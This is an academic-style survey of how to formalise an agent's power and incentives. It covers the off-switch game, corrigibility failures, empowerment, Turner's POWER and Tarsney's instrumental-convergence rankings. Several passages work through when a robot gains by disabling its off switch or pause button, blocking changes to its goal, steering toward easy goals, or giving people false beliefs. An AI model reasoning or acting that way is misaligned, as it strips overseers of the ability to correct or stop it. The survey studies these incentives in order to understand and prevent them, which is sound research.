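| Has goal A, which may change to B | 1 | 0.6 |

The agent in the first row would accept a loss of up to 0.4 to keep both options, while the agent in the last row would accept the same loss to get rid of option B. The economist Robert Strotz studied this second problem in people in the 1950s. Someone who wants to save, but knows that she will later want to spend, may put her money where she can't reach it. The agent could also keep its options and prevent anyone from changing its goal, which is on Bostrom's list of instrumental values. That is often better than removing options, because the agent can still use them if its circumstances change.

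Skyrms gives a condition that distinguishes learning from other changes in belief. An agent regards a coming change in its beliefs as learning if, supposing that it will end up with particular probabilities, it would adopt them now. Its present probability then equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The agent in the first row meets this condition. It now gives A a probability of 0.6, and later it will be certain of A with probability 0.6 and of B with probability 0.4. The agent in the last row is certain now that A is its goal but expects to be certain of B later with probability 0.4, so it doesn't regard the change as learning.

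A designer who wants an agent to learn its values may find it hard to keep the two cases apart. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that an agent that updates its values is also selecting its future values. It can also be seen as a series of agents, each of which determines the values of the next. If such an agent cares only about how well it will satisfy whatever goal it ends up with, and it can influence which goal that is, it has a reason to steer itself towards an easy one. It would then be looking for evidence that favours an easy goal, and Good's theorem does not justify gathering evidence in that way.

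### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the value of flexibility to explain why a robot might let a human switch it off. The robot wants to do whatever is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can tell her about the plan and let her decide.

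Suppose the robot's plan is worth either +2 or −1 to the human, with equal probability, and she knows which. Carrying it out has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the robot defers, she will allow the plan when it is worth +2 and switch the robot off when it is worth −1, so deferring has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The robot therefore gains 0.5 by deferring, which is again the value of flexibility, except that the human makes the final choice.

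Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses what is best for her. It strictly gains if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her. The gain can be very small. In an example that Neth adapts from Stuart Russell, a software assistant thinks a hotel room's value to its user could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking the room at once is worth 40 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user will accept with probability 0.9, and the room will then be worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5, a gain of 0.5.

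The human's decision must also depend on what the plan is worth. If lightning tripped the off switch half the time regardless of the plan, leaving the switch connected would be worth only 0.25 in the first example, so the robot should disable it.

### When deferring stops paying

Real people fall between the perfect judge and the lightning. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth 1 − 1.5*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below a third. The limit is lower for a more confident robot. The assistant with the hotel room should book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent. A robot certain that its plan is good should act if there is any chance that the human will err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that, when the human is boundedly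 rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value of its plan follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C),

where π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as it gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is strong when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions closely follow the value of the plan. It is weak when the robot is confident and she would often overrule it. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler wouldn't know when to press a big red off switch, so it would be irresponsible to offer one.

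Human error also makes deferring different from learning. Good's theorem applies to an agent that hears the answer and then makes its own choice. A robot that defers gives up the option of ignoring the human's choice. Neth calculates that if the user's answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time, asking and obeying is worth slightly less than 40 to the assistant, and asking and then deciding for itself is worth exactly 40, because it would book the room whatever the user said. Good's theorem still gives the assistant no reason to avoid listening, but it does not guarantee that the assistant will stop when told.

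A robot with sensible beliefs may be right to overrule someone who makes mistakes, but Neth points out that giving a robot the correct initial beliefs about human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying those preferences correctly, and designers wanted robots to be uncertain because they couldn't do that. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of the harm an error can cause. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on her tastes. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot mistakes the −50 for 54. A robot with the error is still suitably unsure about her tastes, but it thinks the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever they are, so nothing she tells it, including an instruction to shut down, will change its choice. The loss of 50 occurs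 in 5 per cent of cases, which is enough to make the robot harmful on average.

In Carey's example, the human's expected benefit is 0.9 if programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction. But a robot with the error will avoid situations in which she can give that instruction, if it is able to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. More uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *Human Control* (2023) reports that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept corrections across plausible toy examples.

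A robot may also be able to learn everything it needs without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. If there were another, the robot could disable its off switch, find out whether its plan was worth +2 or −1, and then decide whether to carry it out. That would be worth 1, the same as deferring to a human who never makes mistakes and more than deferring to one who sometimes does. A robot that expects to have this opportunity later has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off now. Uncertainty makes a robot defer only while it can still learn something from the human, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference.

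This would be harmless if the robot always learned the right answer, since it would then do what the human wanted. But suppose the plan is really worth −10, a value the robot never considered, and all the evidence it can gather favors +2 over −1. The robot will become certain that the plan is good, and when the human reaches for the switch, it will conclude that she is making a mistake.

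## Should power be counted in options or averaged over goals?

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals could measure its power by counting its options. A ticket valid for five towns would then confer more power than one valid for three, and nobody would have to guess how likely the traveller is to want to visit each town. Economists have worked out what one must accept to measure freedom of choice this way.

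### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compared menus by the freedom they give the person choosing. They used three axioms:

1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. If we add the same new option to two menus, the comparison between them stays the same.

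Only one transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks menus by the number of options on them. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives a proof, which we can illustrate with tickets to four destinations. By the first axiom, a ticket for only the coast offers as much freedom as a ticket for only the lake. By the third axiom, the two still tie if we add the mountains to both, so a ticket for the coast or the mountains ties with one for the lake or the mountains. A ticket for only the mountains also ties with one for only the city, so if we add the lake to both, lake-or-mountains ties with lake-or-city. By transitivity, coast-or-mountains ties with lake-or-city, although they have no destination in common. The same reasoning shows that any two tickets with the same number of destinations tie.

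We still have to show that more options are better. By the second axiom, a ticket for the coast or the mountains ranks above a ticket for the coast alone. If we add the lake to both, a ticket for three towns ranks above a ticket for the coast or the lake. All two-town tickets tie, so the three-town ticket ranks above every one of them.

Pattanaik and Xu called the counting rule a "naive principle" and didn't recommend it. Their theorem is useful because each axiom looks harmless, so anyone who thinks counting is too crude has to decide which axioms to reject.

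### Hopping, duplicates and worthless options

The economist Amartya Sen criticized the first axiom with an example about getting home from the office. He would have one option if he were allowed only to hop home on one leg, and also one if he were allowed only to walk home normally. Sen thought it absurd to say that he would have the same effective freedom in both cases, since he would much rather walk.

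His objection is strong when we know what people want or can safely guess. It is weaker when we know nothing about the agent's goal, because some possible agents would prefer to hop. If power should not depend on which goal an agent has, then a ticket to the coast and an equally reliable ticket to the mountains must count as giving equal power.

Duplicate options cause more trouble because of the third axiom. Suppose one traveller has a ticket for the 9 o'clock coast train and another has a ticket for the mountain train. These options tie by the first axiom. If both travellers are also offered a second coast train, which leaves at the same time from the next platform, their options still tie by the third axiom, even though one traveller can now choose between the coast and the mountains and the other can only go to the coast. How much an option adds depends on the other options available,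 which Kreps's axioms allow but the third axiom rules out. Barberà and colleagues note that any method of giving similar options less weight needs a definition of similarity.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden tried to exclude worthless options. They call an option significant if a reasonable person in the agent's position might prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. No transitive ranking can satisfy these two principles and the first axiom if every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Walking is then significant on a menu of both and hopping is not, so that menu offers more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone. But the first axiom ranks the two single-option menus equally.

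The contradiction goes away if we allow every goal, since hopping is then best for at least one of them. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting only the options that are best for at least one reasonable preference. If we allow every goal, every distinct outcome is best for some goal, so this count equals the number of distinct outcomes. Counting is therefore a defensible way to rank positions when the agent can reach each outcome with certainty and we have agreed on which outcomes are distinct.

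Sugden also pointed out that a new option may be so obviously better than the rest that the agent no longer has to think. This matters if we value choosing because it exercises our judgement, as John Stuart Mill did. But it doesn't mean the agent has lost power, since it can still do everything it could do before.

Counting options is a poor way to measure how much power an agent gains. A shopper with a fixed budget can usually buy infinitely many combinations of goods, so Pattanaik and Xu used the volume of affordable combinations instead of their number. Doubling the shopper's income multiplies that volume by four if there are two goods and by 1,024 if there are ten. Both increases reflect the benefit of more money, but it would be odd to conclude that the shopper's power grows 256 times as much when there are ten goods. Counting also leaves out reliability, since a mountain train is one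 option however often it runs.

### Counting in bits

Computer scientists have a related measure that can deal with chance. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a way of measuring an agent's control over its surroundings without giving it a goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, define it for an agent that can observe which state it is in. The agent chooses a sequence of *h* actions, A, and ends up in some state S′. Its empowerment is

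max I(A; S′),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits one learns about A by observing S′, and the maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its sequences. In information theory this maximum is the capacity of a communication channel.

A traveller who can reliably reach any of four towns can send a friend one of four messages by choosing where to turn up, which is 2 bits of information. A second train to the same town adds nothing, because she would send the same message by taking it. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in *h* steps, so it ranks positions in the same order as counting those states. An agent that is dead or has broken down completely has 0 bits of empowerment.

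Now suppose there are two towns, and a clerk sends the traveller to the wrong one a fifth of the time. Her friend can no longer be sure which town she chose, and her empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.28. If the clerk sends her to the wrong town half the time, it falls to 0.

But an unreliable train doesn't always reduce empowerment. The open ticket let our traveller choose between the coast and the mountains. She was sure to reach the coast, but she reached the mountains with probability 0.8 and otherwise went home. A friend who finds her at home knows that she tried for the mountains. Because the result always reveals her choice, the ticket gives her 1 bit of empowerment, and it would still do so if the mountain train ran 99 days in 100, or one day in 100. Empowerment depends on how clearly an agent's choices show in the result, which is not quite the same as how reliably it can get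 what it might want.

The definition also assumes that the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions at the start. It therefore leaves out the advantage of reacting to what happens, which was the reason for keeping options open in the examples about learning a goal.

An agent that only maximises its empowerment sometimes does something useful by accident, such as balancing a simulated pendulum or bicycle upright, as Catenacci Volpi and Polani mention. To make it useful deliberately, they propose goal-directed empowerment, in which the agent must choose its actions with probabilities that achieve some minimum average value for its current goal. Suppose four actions lead to four different states, two worth 10 to the agent and two worth 6. If the agent needs an average of only 8, it can use all four actions equally and has 2 bits of empowerment. If it needs 9, it must choose one of the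 two better actions at least 75% of the time, which leaves 1.81 bits. If it needs 10, it can use only the two better actions and has 1 bit.

Committing to a goal therefore reduces an agent's empowerment, and staying empowered usually reduces its reward. Catenacci Volpi and Polani think the lost reward is worth it in the long run when an agent's goals change often and unexpectedly, and they apply their method to problems in which an agent has uncertain goals or puts off committing to one. Accepting this loss makes sense for the designer of a robot that will get a new task next week. It makes less sense for the robot itself if it cares only about this week's task, because it would give up reward on that task to prepare for tasks it doesn't care about.

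### Journeys with the same number of bits

Turner and colleagues find in an appendix that empowerment sometimes mismeasures control. Their first complaint is that someone has to choose the horizon *h*, which can greatly affect the result. Suppose a shuttle takes a traveller from a station to whichever of four towns she chooses and brings her back the next day. After an odd number of days she could be in any of the four towns, so her empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number she is always at the station, so it is 0. A longer horizon doesn't resolve this, because the value keeps alternating forever.

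They also show that two positions can have the same empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control. Suppose a traveller will spend one night in town A or town B and then settle in town C or town D. With the first ticket, A leads only to C and B only to D. With the second, she can go from either A or B to either C or D. Both tickets give her 1 bit of empowerment after one step and at every later step. But if she wants to spend the night in A and settle in D, she needs the second ticket.

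Turner and colleagues accept that one could repair empowerment, for example by measuring an agent's influence over the whole path it takes and not only over where it is after *h* steps. But they believe POWER suits Markov decision processes better because its definition is based on optimal value.

### From average value to POWER

If we don't know an agent's reward function R but have a probability distribution over it, we can calculate the optimal value of a state *s* for each possible R and average the results. As in the Kreps formula, we choose the best course of action separately for each goal before averaging.

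This average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward the agent gets for starting in *s*, which it cannot change. It also depends heavily on the discount rate. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step gets a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, and which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the reward for the starting state and rescale what is left:

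POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where V\* is the optimal value and E is the average over reward functions. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is then the weighted average reward that the agent can expect from the next step onwards, if it does as well as possible for whichever goal it turns out to have.

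They illustrate the definition with three states whose rewards are independent, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

If the agent is in a dead end, it stays there whatever its goal. Its expected reward is the average of one draw, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

Suppose instead that the agent can settle permanently in either of two states. It will choose the one with the higher reward. The chance that both rewards are below some number *x* is *x*², so the average of the larger reward is 2/3, and this position has a POWER of 2/3.

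In the remaining case the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it can't stay in the second state and has to come straight back. If its present state is better, it stays. If the second state is better, it goes back and forth, and spends every other step in the second state, beginning with the next one. Those visits have a share 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight, and the returns have the rest, γ/(1 + γ). On its visits the agent gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. On its returns it gets a single draw, which averages 1/2. (If it never leaves, we can divide up its time in the same way without changing the answer.) So its POWER is

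(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. An agent that cares almost entirely about the next step gets nearly 2/3, since it can reach either state in time. A very patient agent gets about 0.58. At every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, the position is better than the dead end and worse than a free choice between two permanent homes.

POWER also gives the expected answers for the journeys above. The shuttle's POWER at the station approaches 0.65 as γ approaches 1, so there is no need to choose between odd and even days. On the trip through A or B to C or D, the ticket that allows any combination has a POWER of 2/3, while the ticket with fixed connections has about 0.62 when γ is 0.5.

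### Why the hundredth option adds so little

The calculation for two states extends to any number. If an agent can go straight to any of *n* end states and stay there, its POWER is the average of the largest of the *n* rewards. The chance that all *n* rewards are below *x* is *x*ⁿ, so this average is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is also the highest POWER possible in a world with *n* states and these rewards, because no agent can do better than spend all its time in the best state.

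| End states within reach | Empowerment in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.99 |

Going from one end state to two adds 1/6 to POWER, and going from nine to ten adds 1/110. A new end state helps only if it is better than all the others. This becomes less likely as their number grows, and even when it happens, the previous best was probably nearly as good.

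All the columns put the positions in the same order, but the choice of measure matters when there is a risk. Suppose an agent can be sure of four end states, or take a gamble that leaves it with 100 or with one, each with probability 0.5. The gamble averages 50.5 end states and 3.3 bits, compared with four end states and 2 bits for playing safe, so it is better by either count. But its average POWER is only about 0.75, compared with 0.80 for playing safe. An agent that already has plenty of options has much more to lose than to gain. This is because the rewards being averaged can't exceed 1, and a distribution that allowed very large rewards would favour the gamble more.

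Reversible steps make little difference to POWER if the agent is patient. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent in either of two states can move to the other with certainty in one step. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of the two states then differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Large differences come from steps that the agent can't quickly reverse, such as building the dam in the wild valley.

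### Which goals, and how well pursued?

Averaging over goals requires a distribution over them, and the answer can depend on which one is used, even if it treats all outcomes alike. We left open whether a traveller has more power with a ticket that is sure to get her to either of two towns, or with one for any of ten other towns by trains that run only half the time and otherwise leave her at home. If the reward at each place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the first ticket has a POWER of 0.67 and the second about 0.70. If instead each place, including home, has a 0.9 chance of being worth 1 to her and is otherwise worth 0, the first ticket has a POWER of 0.99 and the second only 0.95. She would then be happy almost anywhere, so having ten towns to choose from instead of two adds little, and it doesn't make up for the risk of being left with only home.

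The choice of distribution would matter less if positions that are good for one goal were usually good for others. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, Turner gave some informal reasons to expect this. A dead agent can't achieve anything, and an agent that becomes faster probably gets better at many things at once. He had earlier worked on a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals, in the hope of also preserving its ability to do what its designers want. He reported that in follow-up work a single random goal was enough for good results, even in fairly large environments. But breaking or blocking something in those environments tended to be bad for many goals, so the results are weaker evidence about choices like the one between our two tickets, where different goals favour different positions.

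POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. A thief who doesn't know the code to a safe could still open it by typing the right four digits, so POWER treats him as being as powerful as the owner. Turner and colleagues make the same point about choosing a winning lottery ticket, and they suggest using the best policy the agent knows for each goal instead of the best possible one.

In one example, an agent can go left or right and has an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half of its actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one end state, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that knew everything would have a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. For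 practical purposes, it can reach only one end state on the right, with an average reward of 1/2, so it has more power on the left.

The agent's power at the starting point grows as it learns, although its options stay the same. Its power is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 if it ever learns to reach all five.

### The trouble with utility scales

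The third assumption is that we can compare how much is at stake under different goals. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to care only about music or only about hiking, and wants to know whether the agent would have more power in a city or in a village.

| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the goal is music | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Value if the goal is hiking | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 |
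| Value if the goal is hiking, doubled | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| New average | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The city has the higher average until we double the numbers for hiking, and then the village does. As with the two diners, the agent's choices can't tell us which set of numbers to use. (Adding the same amount to both of a hiker's numbers would be harmless, because it would raise both averages equally.)

Giving each goal's best outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0 would put the goals on a common scale, but the comparison would then depend on places the agent can't reach. Suppose the best hiking is in a distant mountain range, twice as good as the village and out of reach from either place. For hiking, the range gets 1, the village 0.5 and the city 0.2, which leaves the city with more power overall. If the range disappeared, the village would become the best place to hike and would get 1, and the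 city would get 0.4. The village would then have more power, even though the agent could do the same things in each place as before.

Turner and colleagues draw every reward from the same range, which settles the scale by assumption but doesn't give each preference equal weight. If there are only two outcomes, an agent that values them at 0.9 and 0.1 has the same preferences, including over lotteries, as an agent that values them at 0.51 and 0.49. Yet the first has 40 times as much influence on a comparison between getting one outcome and getting the other. This unequal weighting doesn't affect the answer when two positions differ only in the names of their outcomes, because the larger and smaller stakes balance out, but it may in other cases.

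### Measuring the power of people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the problem of scale by allowing only goals that a person either achieves or doesn't. They want a robot to increase people's power without having to guess what anyone is trying to do. For each possible goal *g*, such as ending up at the coast, they calculate the probability V(*g*) that the person would achieve it if she wanted to. Her power in bits is

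W = log₂ Σ V(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum is over all the goals and ζ is a number greater than 1. If she can be sure of achieving any one of *k* goals, she has log₂ *k* bits, as with empowerment. Since every V lies between 0 and 1, no goal can dominate the sum because of its large utilities. The price is that a goal someone would die for counts exactly as much as a whim.

A higher exponent ζ gives more weight to reliability. Heitzig and Potham compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two further outcomes. With ζ = 1, both choices are worth 1 bit. With ζ = 2, which they use in their experiment, the choice between coin tosses is worth 0 bits. The open ticket is worth 0.75 bits if the mountain train runs 80 days in 100 and 0.99 bits if it runs 99 days in 100, a difference that empowerment did not capture. The unreliable ticket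 to ten towns is worth more than the reliable ticket to two towns if ζ is below about 2.5, and less if ζ is higher.

This preference for reliability also has an odd effect on people who can't influence anything. A prisoner whose fate is already settled has 0 bits of power. A prisoner whose jailers will draw lots between four fates achieves each "goal" with probability 1/4, so with ζ = 2 he has −2 bits. Empowerment is 0 for both, and since neither can influence what happens, it is hard to see why one should have less power than the other.

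In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person sometimes follows habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions, more consistently the higher a parameter β is. Because she can choose badly, having more options can reduce her power. Suppose each of *k* options achieves a different goal. As *k* grows, she could achieve more goals but is also more likely to pick the wrong option. Her power is greatest when *k* is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options it is only 1.5 bits, because she would pick the right one about 17 per cent of the time.

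The measure therefore fails the test that adding options never reduces power. We could defend that test against Gallow's objection by treating the drawbacks of a long menu as part of the outcomes, but that doesn't help here, because the outcomes are the same and the person is just more likely to make a mistake. It seems right to say that she could do more with 100 options but would achieve less. Anyone designing an assistant for real people would care more about what she would achieve.

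When Heitzig and Potham calculate one person's power, they average over what everyone else might want and how those people would then behave, so one person's power can depend on how stubborn another is. Suppose two friends share a pizza with one of two toppings. Each is equally likely to want either, and they toss a coin if they disagree. Each gets the topping he wants with probability 0.75, so with ζ = 2 he has 0.17 bits of power. If his friend would accept either topping, he would have 1 bit.

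When combining different people's power, Heitzig and Potham give more weight to those who have little. If a robot takes away a person's last choice between two options, it can't make up for this by giving any number of extra options to someone who already has at least two. POWER has no counterpart to this rule because it averages over the possible goals of a single agent.

Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from a green square she wanted to reach. The robot had no information about the square, and its objective counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the person's way. The simulated world was simple and had only one person, and they call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to find faults.

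They also describe some incentives that people might not like. A robot that greatly increases people's power might disable a button that would destroy it, because people would have less power without its help. It might even disable its pause button. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave if that would help them achieve more.

The remaining difficulty is that both measures depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose a traveller can go to the coast or the mountains. If we list the coast's ten beaches separately, she has 11 options instead of two, her empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 3.5, and her POWER with uniform rewards rises from 0.67 to 0.92. Heitzig and Potham considered treating each final state as a separate goal, but rejected this for complex environments, partly because the goals would change whenever someone described the world in more detail.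 They prefer broader goals, such as reaching any beach. These keep the traveller's power the same however finely we list the beaches, but only if we assume that she will never care which beach she reaches.

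## Can positions be ranked by power without giving each goal a probability?

We need a probability distribution over goals to calculate POWER, and changing the distribution can change which of two positions has more of it. Tarsney tries to avoid choosing a distribution. He assumes only that we know almost nothing about the agent's goal, and he looks for rankings of positions that would help us predict the agent's choices under every distribution consistent with this ignorance.

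### Goals dealt from a shuffled pack

Tarsney describes a position in a finite decision tree by the set of lotteries the agent can get from there. He assumes that there are at least three possible final outcomes and that the agent can leave any choice to a random device. The set therefore contains every mixture of its lotteries, so adding a duplicate train or an offer to toss a coin between two trains doesn't change it.

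We don't know the agent's utility function, but Tarsney puts three conditions on the distribution it comes from:

1. *Symmetric.* If we take any assignment of utilities and shuffle them among the outcomes, the new assignment is exactly as likely as the old one. We can imagine someone writing utilities on cards in any way she likes and then dealing them to the outcomes from a well-shuffled pack.
2. *Regular.* No kind of goal has zero probability in advance. However narrow a range of utilities we pick for each outcome, there is some chance that the agent's utilities all fall within those ranges.
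3. *Almost surely non-uniform.* The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. Tarsney's reason is that such a system would in effect have no goals, so it would hardly count as an agent.

A random agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn from a distribution like this, and who picks at random between equally good options. The conditions allow populations where nearly every agent wants only one outcome, as well as populations where nearly every agent would be happy with any outcome but one.

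Gallow assumes more than Tarsney when he asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He assumes that every outcome has the same average utility, that an outcome's utility is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it, and that utilities are independent, so learning one outcome's utility gives no information about the others. Tarsney leaves out independence because he wants only assumptions that ignorance clearly justifies.

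Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, and some ranking puts one above the other. The ranking is *weakly* instrumentally convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every pair the ranking compares and every distribution that meets the three conditions.

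### Keeping every option and gaining another

Tarsney's simplest power relation is inclusion. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. The open ticket, which lets our traveller choose between the coast and the mountain train, gives more power in this sense than the fixed ticket to the coast.

Inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Some travellers strictly prefer the open ticket to the fixed one, and the rest are indifferent and toss a coin. Suppose each traveller wants only one outcome, which is equally likely to be the coast, the mountains or home. Those who want the mountains prefer the open ticket. So do those who want to be at home, because the mountain train runs only 80 days in 100 and they stay at home on the other days. A random traveller then chooses the open ticket with probability 5/6. If each traveller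 instead wants only to avoid one of the three places, the probability is 2/3. With independent and uniform utilities, it is 3/4. The probability depends on the distribution of utilities, but it is always above a half.

The general proof uses the triangle in which we drew lotteries over three dishes. Take a lottery that is in the larger set but not the smaller one. We can draw a straight line that separates this lottery from the smaller set. That line is an indifference line for some utility function that ranks the lottery above everything in the smaller set. A small enough change to the utilities won't reverse this preference, so a whole range of goals favours the larger set, and regularity gives that range a positive probability. No goal favours the smaller set, so the larger one must be the more likely choice.

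The same line-drawing argument shows that one position includes another exactly when every possible goal values the first at least as highly as the second. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses this fact to compare people's power without any distribution over goals. The comparison is only partial. If one person is rich but housebound and another is poor but mobile, each can do things the other can't, so neither ranks above the other. But any numerical measure of power that never falls when the set of options grows must score a position at least as high as any position it includes. Two such measures can therefore rank two positions in opposite orders only if neither position includes the other.

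Oberman extends the comparison to people who don't fully control what they do. Suppose a traveller follows her phone's directions one day in five and otherwise goes where she intended. We count only what she can guarantee whatever the directions are. If she wants to reach the coast, she can guarantee a probability of 0.8, and the same for the mountains. If she starts following the phone two days in five, both probabilities fall to 0.6. She has lost power whichever place she wants to reach, so we don't need to know how likely she is to want each one.

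Inclusion is harder to satisfy than it looks, because greater reliability counts as more power only for an agent that can also choose to fail. For example, inclusion doesn't rank a mountain train that runs 99 days in 100 above one that runs 80 days in 100, because a traveller who wants to end up at home prefers the less reliable train. It does rank the more reliable train higher if she can also choose to stay at home, because she can then imitate the other train by staying at home about one day in five and taking the more reliable train on the other days.

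### When every goal gains

Suppose a company sells mystery trips to the coast, the mountains or the lake, and these are the only possible outcomes. A customer with a basic ticket goes to each place with probability 1/3. A customer with a preference ticket names a place, then goes there with probability 3/5 and to each of the other two with probability 1/5.

The preference ticket is better for every customer who isn't indifferent between all three places. Its advantage is 0.4 times the difference between the utility of her favourite place and the average utility of the three. This is an example of Tarsney's second relation, interiority. A lottery is in the interior of a set if we can move a little probability from any outcome to any other and still have a lottery in the set. One position is more powerful than another in this sense if every lottery the weaker position offers is in the interior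 of the stronger position's set.

Interiority is absolutely convergent. The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes, so it prefers some outcome to another. If we take the best lottery available from the weaker position and move a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one, we get a lottery with higher expected utility. This new lottery is available from the stronger position, so the agent will choose that position.

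But few pairs of positions satisfy this relation. If an agent in the weaker position can rule out even one outcome, no position is more powerful in this sense, because that outcome's probability is already zero and can't be lowered. The stronger position must also let the agent adjust the probability of every outcome in every direction. With a thousand possible outcomes, that takes at least a thousand different lotteries.

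### Changing the names of the outcomes

A ticket for the mountains or the lake seems to give more power than a ticket for the coast alone, but inclusion doesn't rank them, because the first doesn't cover the coast. Tarsney's third relation, permuted inclusion, lets us rename the outcomes on one ticket before we compare the two. If we swap the names of the coast and the mountains on the second ticket, it becomes a ticket for the mountains, which is one of the two options on the first ticket.

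To see why renaming makes sense, suppose we swap the names of two outcomes in the weaker position and call the result its twin. For every goal under which the weaker position is better than its twin, swapping the utilities of those two outcomes gives a goal under which the twin is better. By symmetry the two goals are equally likely, so a random agent is as likely to prefer the twin as the original. The stronger position offers everything the twin does, so the agent is at least as likely to choose it as to choose the weaker one. Permuted inclusion is therefore weakly convergent.

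It isn't strictly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, with our places as the outcomes, a traveller chooses between a northern line with one train and a southern line with two:

| | Coast | Mountains | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern train | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Southern slow train | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Southern fast train | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the coast and the mountains, the northern train becomes the southern slow train, so the southern line has more power by permuted inclusion. But the lake has the same probability on every train, so the traveller goes north if she prefers the coast and south if she prefers the mountains. The two preferences are equally likely. The fast train benefits only travellers who would have gone south without it. With independent and uniform utilities, the southern line is worth 0.53 on average and the northern line 0.50, so an average over goals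 ranks the southern line higher even though travellers are no more likely to choose it.

Tarsney allows any renaming, which is too generous. The argument about twins works only if the renaming swaps outcomes in pairs, a condition that Turner and colleagues include in their own definition of a copy. Here are three more trains:

| | Coast | Mountains | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
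| Green | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If we rename the coast as the mountains, the mountains as the lake and the lake as the coast, the red train becomes the green one. On Tarsney's definition, each train then has at least as much power as the other, so a random traveller should be equally likely to take either. But if each traveller wants only one of the three places, two-thirds take the green train, because it has better odds for the mountains and for the lake. If each wants only to avoid one place, two-thirds take the red train. The twin argument fails because applying the same renaming again turns the green train into the blue one instead of back into the red one. Tarsney's results hold if we only allow renamings that swap places in pairs, with any number of pairs swapped at once. His own examples use only such swaps.

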